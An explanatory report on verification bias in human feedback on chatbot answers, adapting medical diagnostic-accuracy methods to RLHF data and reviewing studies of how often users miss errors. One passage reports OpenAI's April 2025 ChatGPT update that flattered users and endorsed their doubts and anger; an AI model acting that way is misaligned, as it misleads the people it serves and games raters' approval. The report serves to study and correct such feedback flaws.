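# Verification bias in human feedback on AI answers: how to detect it, measure it and correct for it

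## What verification bias is and why feedback on AI answers can have it

Verification bias is an error in estimates of how accurate a test is. It arises when researchers check only some of the test's results by a more reliable method, and the results they check differ systematically from those they don't. Statisticians call this form partial verification bias. Medicine has long had this problem because the more reliable method is often a biopsy or heart catheterization, and doctors have good reasons not to put an apparently healthy person through either.

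People who judge AI answers can produce the same kind of error. Companies that build chatbots collect human verdicts on a large scale and use them for training. A verdict can be a flag, which marks an answer as wrong, or an approval, which states or implies that the answer is acceptable. Raters can flag only the errors they notice. Someone with no training in pharmacology who asks a chatbot whether two drugs are safe together may well approve a fluent but wrong reply. Unless somebody later verifies the reply, which means checking whether it is right by a better method than the user's impression, the company will record a satisfied user and no error. Companies could therefore record the fewest errors in the subjects where people are least able to check the answers.

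### How feedback becomes training data

Much of this feedback enters training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The RLHF Book, a textbook by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers by how much people would like them. Finally, the first model, now called the policy, writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. No human has to read these answers. The reward model applies what it learned from the raters' preferences, including their mistakes, to answers that no rater saw.

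The usual raw material is the preference pair: a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense. It only beat the alternative, and both may be wrong. To turn such choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, as Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, did for Meta's social chatbots. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the model sets

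P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

so that equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means that A wins about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible. Correctness enters the calculation only through those choices. If raters in some subject cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one and go by tone or length, the scores in that subject will track tone or length.

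Thumbs up and thumbs down are cheaper to collect, since users supply them for free. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to ChatGPT that April added a reward signal based on them. The company notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it doesn't say what the absence of a thumbs-down means. Nie and colleagues had to decide that before they could train on such signals. For most of the user reactions they studied, they trained a classifier on a label of 1 if the reaction occurred and 0 if it did not. In the thumbs-down data, a correct answer and a wrong answer whose error the user missed are therefore both labeled 0. To select training examples, they ended up using the predicted thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. That is a sensible measure of whether a social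 chatbot is engaging, which was Meta's goal, but it would be weak evidence that an answer was true.

Users also correct chatbots in plain words. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on users' follow-up messages in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. A language model sorted 10,000 of these messages. About 82% expressed no view of the preceding answer, 17% were negative (pointing out an error, for example) and 1% were positive. To find more positive examples, the researchers counted engaged follow-up questions as mild approval. They also relabelled about 12,310 neutral cases as positive because the user had shown satisfaction with a similar exchange within two turns. A spot check supported this reasoning in 18 of 20 such cases, but the sample is small, and a user who believed a wrong answer may also ask an engaged follow-up question.

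Corrections carry information about truth. On a benchmark that tests whether a reward model can pick out correct answers, the larger of the two models that Peng and colleagues trained scored 65.6%, slightly above all eight conventional reward models in the comparison. The model evidently learned something from the errors that users caught, but the answers with errors they missed either dropped out of the data or entered it as approvals.

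The RLHF Book describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the newest part of the training process. This method avoids much of the problem because a program checks the answers, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution. Human verdicts matter most where no such program exists.

### Five hundred patients

Sensitivity and specificity measure how good a test is. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. To calculate either, researchers need a reference standard, the method they treat as correct about who has the disease. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer and the reference standard is a biopsy.

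| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Disease found | No disease found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 35 |

An analyst who uses only the biopsied patients has 55 people with cancer, of whom the scan flagged 50, and 60 people without it, of whom the scan did not flag 35. Sensitivity is then 91% and specificity 58%. The scan appears to catch nearly every cancer but also to give many false alarms.

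But doctors biopsied three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. Every cancer that the scan missed is in a patient with a normal scan, so most of the missed cancers were never found. If the biopsied patients are typical of everyone with the same scan result, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans have cancer, and so do 50 of the 400 with normal scans. Sensitivity then falls to 57% (67 of 117) and specificity rises to 91% (350 of 383). The scan misses a lot of cancer and seldom raises a false alarm, which is roughly the opposite of the first conclusion. These corrected figures depend on the biopsied patients being typical, and the estimate of missed cancers is based on just five people, so it could be far off by chance.

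Verification bias usually makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) explain in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that this happens when only positive results are verified. In the extreme case where nobody with a normal scan has a biopsy, the verified data contain no missed cancers, so sensitivity comes out at 100% however poor the scan is.

Patients usually go unverified for practical or safety reasons rather than through doctors' carelessness. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) describes a scan for the spread of oesophageal cancer in which surgeons can sample only the spots that light up, so a clean scan gives them nowhere to put the needle. In other cases the reference standard is too dangerous to justify in someone at low risk, or patients drop out. In one prostate study,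 54 of the 145 men who qualified for a biopsy did not have one, and nobody recorded why. *Anticipating missing reference standard data when planning diagnostic accuracy studies* (Naaktgeboren, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) adds that some gaps only make the estimate less precise. If a laboratory loses a few blood samples at random, for example, the remaining group is smaller but still representative.

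Ransohoff and Feinstein described the problem in 1978 as work-up bias, and in 1983 Begg and Greenes published the correction that produces the 57% and 91% above, which takes a few lines of arithmetic. Researchers were slow to take notice. Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, collects some of the early counts. A review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 found unrecognised bias in 26% of them, and another review found the bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease. The problem persisted long after the correction was published. *Verification bias an underrecognized source of error* (2011) covered 776 articles that reported sensitivity or specificity in four radiology journals over three years. Of these, 211 had potential verification bias, and only 17.1% of the 211 acknowledged it. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction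 using scaled inverse probability resampling*, still describe the bias as frequent.

### From patients to answers

The medical vocabulary carries over to feedback on AI answers almost term by term.

| Medical study | Feedback on AI answers |
|---|---|
| Patient | Answer |
| Disease | Error in the answer |
| Screening test | Human verdict |
| Abnormal result | Flag |
| Normal result | Approval |
| Biopsy | Verification, for example by a proof checker or an expert panel |
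| Missed disease | False approval: an approval of a wrong answer whose error the rater did not notice |
| Sensitivity | Share of wrong answers that raters flag |
| Specificity | Share of right answers that raters approve |

The same figures could describe 500 chatbot answers instead of 500 patients. Users flag 100 and approve 400. The company sends 75 of the flagged answers to experts, who confirm 50 errors, and spot-checks 40 of the approved ones, where the experts find 5 more. From the reviewed answers alone, the company would conclude that its users catch 91% of errors, but the better estimate is 57%. About 50 of the approved answers are wrong, and the 45 or so that the review missed could go into training as examples of good answers. A company that investigated only complaints would find no false approvals. Reviewers also face the oesophagus surgeons' difficulty, because an approval,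 unlike many flags, doesn't show them which sentence to check.

Sensitivity can also vary by subject. For example, a chatbot might give 100 answers about cookery and 100 about tax law, with 20 wrong answers in each set. If users notice and flag 80% of the cookery errors and 20% of the tax errors, and never flag a right answer, the company receives 16 flags on cookery and 4 on tax. The chatbot's error rate then appears four times as high on cookery as on tax law, although it is 20% on both.

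Specificity matters as well, because people sometimes flag answers that were right. Peng and colleagues found that users objected when a chatbot had properly refused a sensitive request, and they corrected about 572 such labels in a dataset of roughly 186,000. Without this correction, the smaller of their two reward models scored 28.5% instead of 90.4% on a test of whether it preferred proper refusals when requests were sensitive.

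The most serious limit of the comparison with medicine is the reference standard. A biopsy nearly settles whether a patient has cancer, but it can miss the disease if the needle takes the wrong tissue, and Pavlou and colleagues note that perfect reference standards are rare. Broemeling observes that for some conditions, such as depression, no single test gives a perfect diagnosis. AI answers vary much more in how well they can be checked. A proof checker can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but experts may disagree about a point of law, and there is no agreed standard at all for the social chatbots that Nie and colleagues built, because the aim was an engaging conversation. The medical methods cannot be applied when nobody can state what would make an answer wrong, because the wrong answers that raters missed cannot then be counted.

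Reviewers may also verify some answers by a stronger standard than others, such as running the code for one answer and asking a specialist's opinion on another. Epidemiologists call this differential verification. De Groot and colleagues give the example of a bedside test for elbow fractures. Patients who tested positive were supposed to get an X-ray, while those who tested negative were supposed to get only a structured telephone follow-up about a week later. The original investigators pooled the results of the two checks. Some patients who tested negative had an X-ray anyway, and when de Groot and colleagues used them to recalculate the test's accuracy against X-rays alone, the share of negative results that were correct fell below the 97% wanted for ruling out a fracture.

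In the screening example, every patient had a scan, but most chatbot answers receive no verdict at all. Whoever prepares the training data has to decide whether to count a missing verdict as approval. Preference pairs also fit the table awkwardly, because a rater who picks the better of two wrong answers has approved neither. The choice becomes a false approval only if someone later treats "preferred" as "correct".

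Finally, feedback on one version of a chatbot shapes the answers of the next, whereas a scan does not change the tumours of later patients. The ChatGPT update of April 2025 was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it after three days. The company's early assessment was that several changes together caused this, and that a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The trials before release had looked good, but they also relied partly on these ratings and on user preferences. An estimate of how many errors users catch is therefore specific to the version whose answers they were reading, and versions can change often. Meta's team went through fifteen in under two years.

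## Tracing which answers were checked and which were not

A file of finished ratings seldom records how each answer came to be in it. Before correcting any estimate, a team therefore has to trace its answers from the model's output to the training labels, and record who or what decided at each stage whether an answer went on. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) explains that an analyst can't work out from the data alone why some results are missing, because the reasons lie in how people planned and ran the study. An analyst can test whether subject or length predicts which answers reviewers verified, but not whether they verified wrong answers more often than similar right ones, because nobody knows which of the unverified answers are wrong.

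### Five faults

Suppose a company's chatbot answers tax questions. For each answer, let W be 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be 1 if somebody verified it and 0 otherwise. Let X be everything the company recorded about the answer, including the user's verdict. The checking rate, P(V = 1 | X), is the chance that somebody verifies an answer with that record.

Verification is *missing at random* if, among answers with the same record, right and wrong ones have the same checking rate:

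P(V = 1 | W = 1, X) = P(V = 1 | W = 0, X)

Suppose the company randomly selects half of the flagged answers and a tenth of the approved ones to verify. Flagged answers are more often wrong, but the condition holds because the verdict is on record and, within each group, right and wrong answers are equally likely to be verified. If the company then loses the verdicts, the condition fails, even though the selection was the same. The verified answers would be wrong more often than the others, and nothing left in the record would explain the difference.

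Verification is *missing not at random* if the two sides of the equation differ. This happens if an employee reads the flagged answers, sends the ones that look wrong to a specialist, and doesn't record that first impression. Statisticians also call the two conditions ignorable and non-ignorable. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, found 48 methods for correcting for missing verification or filling it in, and classified them partly by which condition each method assumes.

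If P(V = 1 | X) is zero for some kind of answer that users receive, those answers have *no chance of verification*, which statisticians call a positivity violation. For example, if the company has no tax specialist who reads Welsh, nobody verifies its Welsh answers. Inverse probability weighting can't correct for this, because it weights each verified answer by one divided by its checking rate, and there are no verified Welsh answers to weight. Their error rate can be estimated only by assuming that they resemble the other answers.

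A *false approval* is an approval of an answer with W = 1, such as a thumbs-up for a wrong filing deadline.

The fifth fault is *differential verification*. If the company checks answers about deadlines against the tax authority's calendar but has one accountant check answers about deductions, the two error rates are not comparable. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found only three statistical methods for this problem.

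Missing labels and false approvals are easily confused, but they need different corrections. Suppose the chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. Users rate half of the answers, including 10 of the wrong ones, of which they flag 2 and approve 8. The data then contain 50 missing labels and 8 false approvals. An analyst who counts every rated answer twice, to stand for the unrated ones, gets 4 flags per 100 answers. That correctly estimates what users would have flagged if they had rated every answer, but the true error rate is 20%, and the weighting has turned 8 false approvals into 16. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would also add false approvals. To correct a false approval, somebody has to verify the answer and change its label. Filling the 50 gaps with approvals is also a mistake, because it creates 10 new false ones. Medical researchers sometimes similarly enter every missing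 result as positive, or every one as negative, and Stahlmann and colleagues cite evidence that this substantially biases estimates of accuracy.

### From prompt to training label

| Stage | Who or what decides | Faults it can create |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing prompts for rating | A sampling rule, or people's own choice | Missing at random or not at random; no chance of verification |
| Assigning raters | The vendor or its software | False approval; differential verification |
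| Checking within the time allowed | Deadlines, pay and tools | False approval |
| Responding to an answer | The user | Missing not at random |
| Investigating complaints | Support staff | Missing at random or not at random; no chance of verification |
| Dropping items for disagreement | A filtering rule | Missing not at random; a larger share of false approvals |
| Keeping tasks that a program can score | Whether such a program exists | No chance of verification; differential verification |

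Selection begins with the prompts. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied how well PhD-level specialists verify claims in long AI-written research reports. Each specialist proposed six questions in their own field, then chose the three of the six reports produced that they felt most confident about. Claims in the other three reports had no chance of being checked, and may well have been harder to verify. The researchers then sampled 40 claims from each chosen report, favouring important and risky ones. This sampling does little harm if they keep the scores they used, because an analyst can then give more weight to the less risky claims.

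Companies often test raters before admitting them, to ensure quality. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), candidates had to agree with a set of trusted labels at least 80% of the time before they could start work. A test like this screens out careless people, but if a trusted label is a false approval, the test favours candidates who miss the same error. Admitted raters are then matched with tasks, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that detailed logs of this matching are often missing. Without them, the tax company can't tell whether an approval came from an accountant or from someone who has never filled in a tax return.

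Even a rater with the right expertise may lack the time to check. *DeepFact*'s specialists labelled claims in fields where they had published, knew that the work contained hidden tests, and needed to pass them for full pay, yet they judged only 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly. Four in five of those claims contained a planted error, so the specialists must have misjudged at least about a quarter of the planted errors, even if they also misjudged every sound claim. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), time pressure pushes raters towards superficial features, and an interface that forces an answer hides a rater's uncertainty.

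Users of a finished product decide whether to respond, and most never report whether an answer was right. Someone whose code crashes has more reason to respond than someone whose code runs. Wrong answers are then more likely to receive a verdict, so the missing verdicts are not missing at random.

When staff choose which complaints to investigate, verification is missing at random if they draw lots, but not if they pick the plausible ones without recording why. Either way, if they investigate only complaints, answers that users approved have no chance of being checked. Investigators also usually read the complaint before checking the answer. Stahlmann and colleagues warn about the same arrangement in medicine, where an expert panel that knows the result of the test it is judging can make that test look more accurate than it is.

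Teams then clean the data. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions. They first removed pairs that raters had called a tie or judged to be both bad, because they needed clear choices for their analysis. But a "both bad" vote is the closest thing in preference data to a flag on both answers, so a team that wants to count errors loses useful evidence by deleting it.

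Majority votes can also hide errors. In the first section's example, users caught 80% of errors in cookery and 20% in tax law. If three raters judge each answer independently at those rates, a majority catches about 90% of the cookery errors but only 10% of the tax errors. Keeping only unanimous verdicts is even worse for tax. All three raters approve 51.2% of the wrong answers and all three flag 0.8%, so more than 98% of the wrong answers that remain are ones the raters approved. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) describes three datasets whose creators instead excluded annotators for being inconsistent with their peers. In a subject where most raters miss the errors, this could remove the one person who finds them.

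Developers often favour tasks that a program can score. Lambert's example is a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The poem written with that constraint is preferred over one written without it. This produces reliable labels for the constraint with little effort, but the program doesn't check whether the poem is good. Answers to questions that no program can score are left out of the pool, and if the team later adds human verdicts on them, it mixes two reference standards.

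### Measuring checkability

An answer is checkable if the person rating it could verify it with the time, tools and knowledge they have. Teams can measure this on a sample of answers by recording how long verification takes, which sources the checker opens, what expertise they need, and whether independent experts reach the same conclusion.

The time people spend judging answers varies widely. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators took about three minutes to judge one claim with up to ten web pages supplied. A simple choice between two long answers took 419 seconds in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), and experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) needed 45 to 50 minutes to rank three research reports. Huang and colleagues write that checking a single difficult claim can take hours, and one report may contain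 hundreds of claims. Most of these figures are the time people spent, which can be much shorter than the time a proper check needs. A better way to estimate the time needed is to let a few competent checkers work without a limit, then compare their times with the time ordinary raters get.

The fact-checking annotators recorded the web address and passage that supported each judgment. This is much stronger evidence of a check than knowing that sources were available. The raters whose choices Hou and colleagues analysed could open the cited papers, but it is unclear how often they did. An interface can log some evidence of checking automatically. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes software that tracks the mouse to record which words a rater hovered over and for how long. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) recorded what raters inspected, in what order, and whether they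 went back to it. A rater can read every word of a wrong answer without verifying it, so these logs are better for identifying approvals that involved no check than for confirming that a check took place.

To see what expertise adds, a team can give the same answers to specialists and to ordinary raters. MultiPref, a dataset described in *ResponseRank* (2025), has four verdicts on each pair of answers, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. A large gap between the two groups' verdicts suggests that only specialists can check that pair.

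The experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* agreed only 55% of the time, but they were ranking reports by overall preference, so some of the disagreement was probably a matter of taste. When experts do agree, they may all have overlooked the same thing. To detect this, Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among the rest, making up a quarter of the items. If independent experts still disagree after a thorough check, the team should record the answer as unsettled instead of forcing a verdict.

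An answer that is hard to check can become checkable with better tools. When Huang and colleagues' specialists judged evidence gathered by AI agents instead of searching from scratch, their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9% over four rounds. The subjects and the specialists' qualifications stayed the same, though seeing claims again may also have helped. Labeling all law questions "hard to check" is probably too coarse, and the label can quickly go out of date as tools improve.

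### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open mathematics problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that many of the proofs came in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof, and that the company would add more Lean proofs as it obtained them. About 45% of the papers had some Lean code at release, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about Lean for mathematicians.

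These mathematical results were not all equally easy to check. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the result's formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's own definition. A specialist can read those lines and confirm that the computer checked the intended theorem. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, from a separate project, relies on over 10,000 lines beyond the library. Short statements can also mislead. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

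Hardware also affects which answers can be checked. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the proof's 13 million lines exhausted the memory of the author's computer. The code compiled on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Tracing the release turns up several of the faults. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the posted results cover roughly 9% of them. Outsiders couldn't check the unpublished attempts, so they can't tell from the release how often the model's attempted proofs are right. The Lean code is also unlikely to be missing at random. Nobody can turn an invalid argument into a complete Lean proof without first repairing it, so wrong papers should be more common among those without complete code. But a correct paper may also lack code, because the library has gaps in the paper's field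 or the work was unfinished on release day.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction on which the other two depended. The withdrawals are therefore weak evidence that the unformalised papers are less reliable, since 55% of the papers had no code and one error could easily have fallen among them by chance.

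The Lean code verified different things in different papers. Of 290 results with code, Xena counts about 38 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. A dataset that marked all 290 results as "checked in Lean" would introduce differential verification, and if one of the 38 main theorems turned out to be wrong, its mark would be a false approval. The dataset should record the exact statement that the computer checked for each result.

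### The minimum log

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) lists, for each of its collections of human judgments, who decided, what they were choosing from, what they knew at the time, how the label was produced and how large the scored population was. A team correcting for verification bias needs similar information for each individual answer, including those that never reached a rater.

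| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| How the prompt entered the sample, and from how large a pool | Finding kinds of answer that had no chance of selection |
| Subject, language and model version | Comparing like with like |
| The rater's identifier and expertise, and how the task reached them | Estimating who misses which errors |
| The original verdict, with separate entries for "no response" and "can't tell" | Preventing silence from becoming approval |
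| Minutes spent, sources opened and tools available | Separating a check from an impression |
| Whether anyone verified the answer, who chose it, and the checking rate | Weighting the verified answers |
| The reference standard, the exact claim it covered and the result | Detecting differential verification |
| The stage and rule by which an answer dropped out | Counting the answers that disappeared |

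Teams should keep the rater's original verdict even after verification overturns it. If they overwrite it, they lose the record that a rater approved a wrong answer, and can no longer estimate how many errors raters miss.

Public preference datasets usually lack most of this log. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that an outside analyst typically gets the prompts, the answers and the preferred choice, often with timestamps and sometimes with rater identifiers, but usually without time on task or workload. MultiPref also includes the time spent on each verdict and separates expert raters from crowdworkers. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. An outsider can use timestamps to estimate how long a rater's session lasted, but not to find out which sources the rater opened or which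 answers the developers removed before publication.

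## Do people report fewer errors where they cannot check?

A company with a log like the one above could directly test whether people report fewer errors in answers they cannot check. Few such logs are public, so the evidence comes from experiments, surveys and collections of real conversations, each of which covers only part of the question. People clearly overlook many errors in AI answers. There is much less evidence that they overlook more as checking gets harder, and in one case difficulty made people flag too much.

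### What would settle the question

The number of flags depends on four quantities. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, n the chance that a reader notices the error in a wrong answer, r the chance that a reader who noticed it reports it, and f the chance that a reader flags a right answer. Then

flag rate = e × n × r + (1 − e) × f

The product n × r is the sensitivity of the feedback, and 1 − f is its specificity. A low flag rate can mean that there are few errors, that readers don't notice them, or that readers notice them and say nothing. If readers never flag a right answer, all three situations can produce exactly the same number of flags:

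| Explanation | Answers that are wrong | Errors noticed | Noticed errors reported | Flags per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few errors | 2.5% | 80% | 100% | 2 |
| Unnoticed errors | 20% | 10% | 100% | 2 |
| Unreported errors | 20% | 80% | 12.5% | 2 |

The right remedy depends on why users don't report errors. A simpler feedback button would help if they notice errors and stay silent, but would do almost nothing if they don't notice them.

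To tell the three apart, a study needs user flags and an independent error rate for the same answers. Someone has to verify a random sample, including answers that nobody flagged, without seeing the users' verdicts. The researchers also have to measure checkability separately from the flags, or they may class answers as hard to check just because users rarely flagged them. They can then compare the share of wrong answers that users flagged at each level of checkability, and ask users whether they noticed errors they didn't report.

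Comparing raw numbers of flags isn't enough, because the subject with more flags can also be the one where users miss more errors. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's cookery answers are wrong and users flag 80% of those, while 40% of its tax answers are wrong and users flag 30% of those. For every 100 answers in each subject, users flag 12 tax answers and 8 cookery answers, but they miss 28 wrong tax answers and only 2 wrong cookery answers.

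Even comparing sensitivity between subjects leaves some doubt, because errors about tax may be subtler. A randomised experiment would avoid this problem by showing the same answers to two groups and giving only one the sources, tools and time to check them properly. If that group flagged more of the wrong answers, the ability to check would explain the difference.

### Most users say nothing

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier paper's figure that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of answers that get a rating is probably even lower, since people who give feedback presumably don't rate everything they read.

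At such rates, differences in users' willingness to respond can easily outweigh everything else. If a fifth of answers are wrong, every user notices, and 2% of them respond, the company gets 4 flags per 1,000 answers. If 3% of users respond on one subject and 1% on another, the first subject gets three times as many flags, even though the error rates are the same and users notice errors equally often. No study covered here measures whether response rates differ by subject.

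Follow-up messages are a richer source of feedback than rating buttons. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, annotated every user message after the first in 109 conversations. The conversations came from WildChat, where people used a free chatbot for everyday tasks, and LMSYS, where many people tested and compared models. More than half of the annotated messages contained feedback, which was mostly negative. Praise was rare.

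In Liu and colleagues' 34 WildChat conversations, 30 of the second messages contained feedback. This seems to contradict Peng and colleagues' finding, described in the first section, that about 82% of follow-up messages in WildChat expressed no view of the preceding answer. Much of the gap probably arises because Liu and colleagues counted rephrasing a request or asking for a missing detail as negative feedback, even if the user never called the answer wrong. The labelling method also matters, because when Liu and colleagues had a language model label the same conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that human annotators had identified as feedback.

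In the study, refusals made up less than 3% of the chatbots' answers, whether users had reacted well, badly or not at all, so annoyance at refusals doesn't explain the complaints. Some users praised answers that a developer would not want to reward, thanking the chatbot for going along with an improper request.

But these logs can't show how many errors users did not report. Nobody independently verified the answers, and every annotated conversation continued past the first reply, so the sample excludes anyone who believed a wrong first answer and left.

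### Checking is a habit of some users

People say they check AI answers a good deal. In the survey in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% of participants said they always verify factual content, 51.6% said they always verify numbers, and 47.7% said the same of work-related output. Respondents in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reported only moderate double-checking, and 38.9% said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to do it. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume an answer is accurate until something proves it wrong.

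Researchers who watch people at work see less checking. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. For every system, the students hovered over or clicked on less than a quarter of the references. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references were less accurate. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, but they had explicit instructions to evaluate accuracy, which ordinary users don't have. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), a study of people who could use both web search and a chatbot, also reports almost no attempts at verification when participants used only the chatbot.

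The best measurements come from *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). They gave 199 people six factual questions with a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong, in random order. A browser extension recorded which pages participants opened. Of the participants, 82 consulted a non-AI source for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for one to five.

Participants' general trust in chatbots had the most influence on whether they looked elsewhere. They were also somewhat more likely to do so when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but this effect was much smaller. Neither the particular question nor whether the chatbot was right made a detectable difference. If ordinary users behave similarly, most corrections come from a minority of habitual checkers, and a company would receive few corrections on subjects those people seldom ask about.

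Participants who opened more non-AI pages were no more accurate. Yazan and colleagues had written most of the questions so that search results conflicted, and had chosen the wrong answers from the most common misleading results, so a quick search could easily confirm the error. This result is indirect evidence that checkability matters, because people who try to check may still miss an error when the sources are poor. But the study had no comparison group of easily checked questions, so it can't show how much better people would have done on those.

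Participants who felt familiar with a topic were also worse at rejecting wrong answers about it. A company that used self-rated familiarity to decide which users can check an answer might pick the wrong people.

Presentation may discourage checking as well. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* reports that users questioned Claude's reasoning 3.1 percentage points less often when it produced an "artifact", such as an app or a document, than in other conversations. The Decoder reports from the same analysis, which covered nearly 10,000 conversations, that users also checked facts 3.7 points less often. The differences are small and may arise because users can test an app by running it, which the chat log would not record.

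### Noticing an error and reporting it

*Is That Clear?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted faults in a chatbot's answers and recorded both what participants noticed and what they wrote when requesting changes. Participants whose chatbot asked clarifying questions named the planted fault in 30% of the faulty answers, compared with 38% without clarifying questions. This difference could be due to chance.

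Participants named the fault in 72% of the answers where they said they had noticed it, and in at most 4% of the others. These figures imply that they clearly noticed somewhat less than half of the faults. More faults therefore went unreported because participants did not notice them than because they noticed them and chose not to report them. Including the many cases where participants had a vague suspicion, they were aware of a problem in 73% of the faulty answers without clarifying questions and 63% of those with them.

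Participants in this experiment were already writing a request for changes, so naming a fault took little extra effort. In a real product, a user who has to find a feedback button and gains nothing by pressing it will probably report far fewer than 72% of the errors they notice.

Participants whose chatbot asked clarifying questions named 23% of the faults in passages connected with those questions, compared with 37% of the faults elsewhere. This may be because they felt they had already settled those points with the chatbot. If so, a feature that makes a chatbot seem more careful could reduce the number of reported errors without improving its answers.

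Experts can also notice an error without their final ratings showing it. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system that scores teaching videos. Experts agreed much less with planted errors than with the system's correct outputs, averaging 2.73 against 3.85 on the agreement scale. Yet they revised their own ratings at similar rates, in 21% of cases after seeing a planted error and 17% after a correct output. Experts may be right to leave their ratings alone when the AI is wrong, but a company that stored only the final ratings would lose the evidence that they had spotted the errors.

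### Errors that raters missed

One of the oldest studies, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), comes closest to the full test. The researchers asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, mostly news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by the language models of the time. A separate group gave the same texts an overall quality score from 1 to 5. The researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered this score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, much more than factual errors or statements that misrepresented the request.

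Other crowdworkers had noticed these factual errors, so some people in the pool could spot them. The people giving overall scores may have missed the errors because nobody told them to look, or may have noticed them but cared more about something else. Either way, if a company collected only overall scores, its data would reflect factual errors much less than refusals.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully annotated 300 outputs themselves for each kind of error. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers found more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

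This is fairly good evidence that tone affects which errors people report, and that they under-report factual errors. It has three weaknesses as a test of whether people report fewer errors when they cannot check. The researchers acknowledge that their own annotations were not strictly unbiased. The study compares overall error rates, so some crowdworkers may have flagged right answers while others missed wrong ones. Crowdworkers also under-reported statements that misrepresented the request, which was on their screen, so at least part of the shortfall came from a lack of effort or attention rather than an inability to check.

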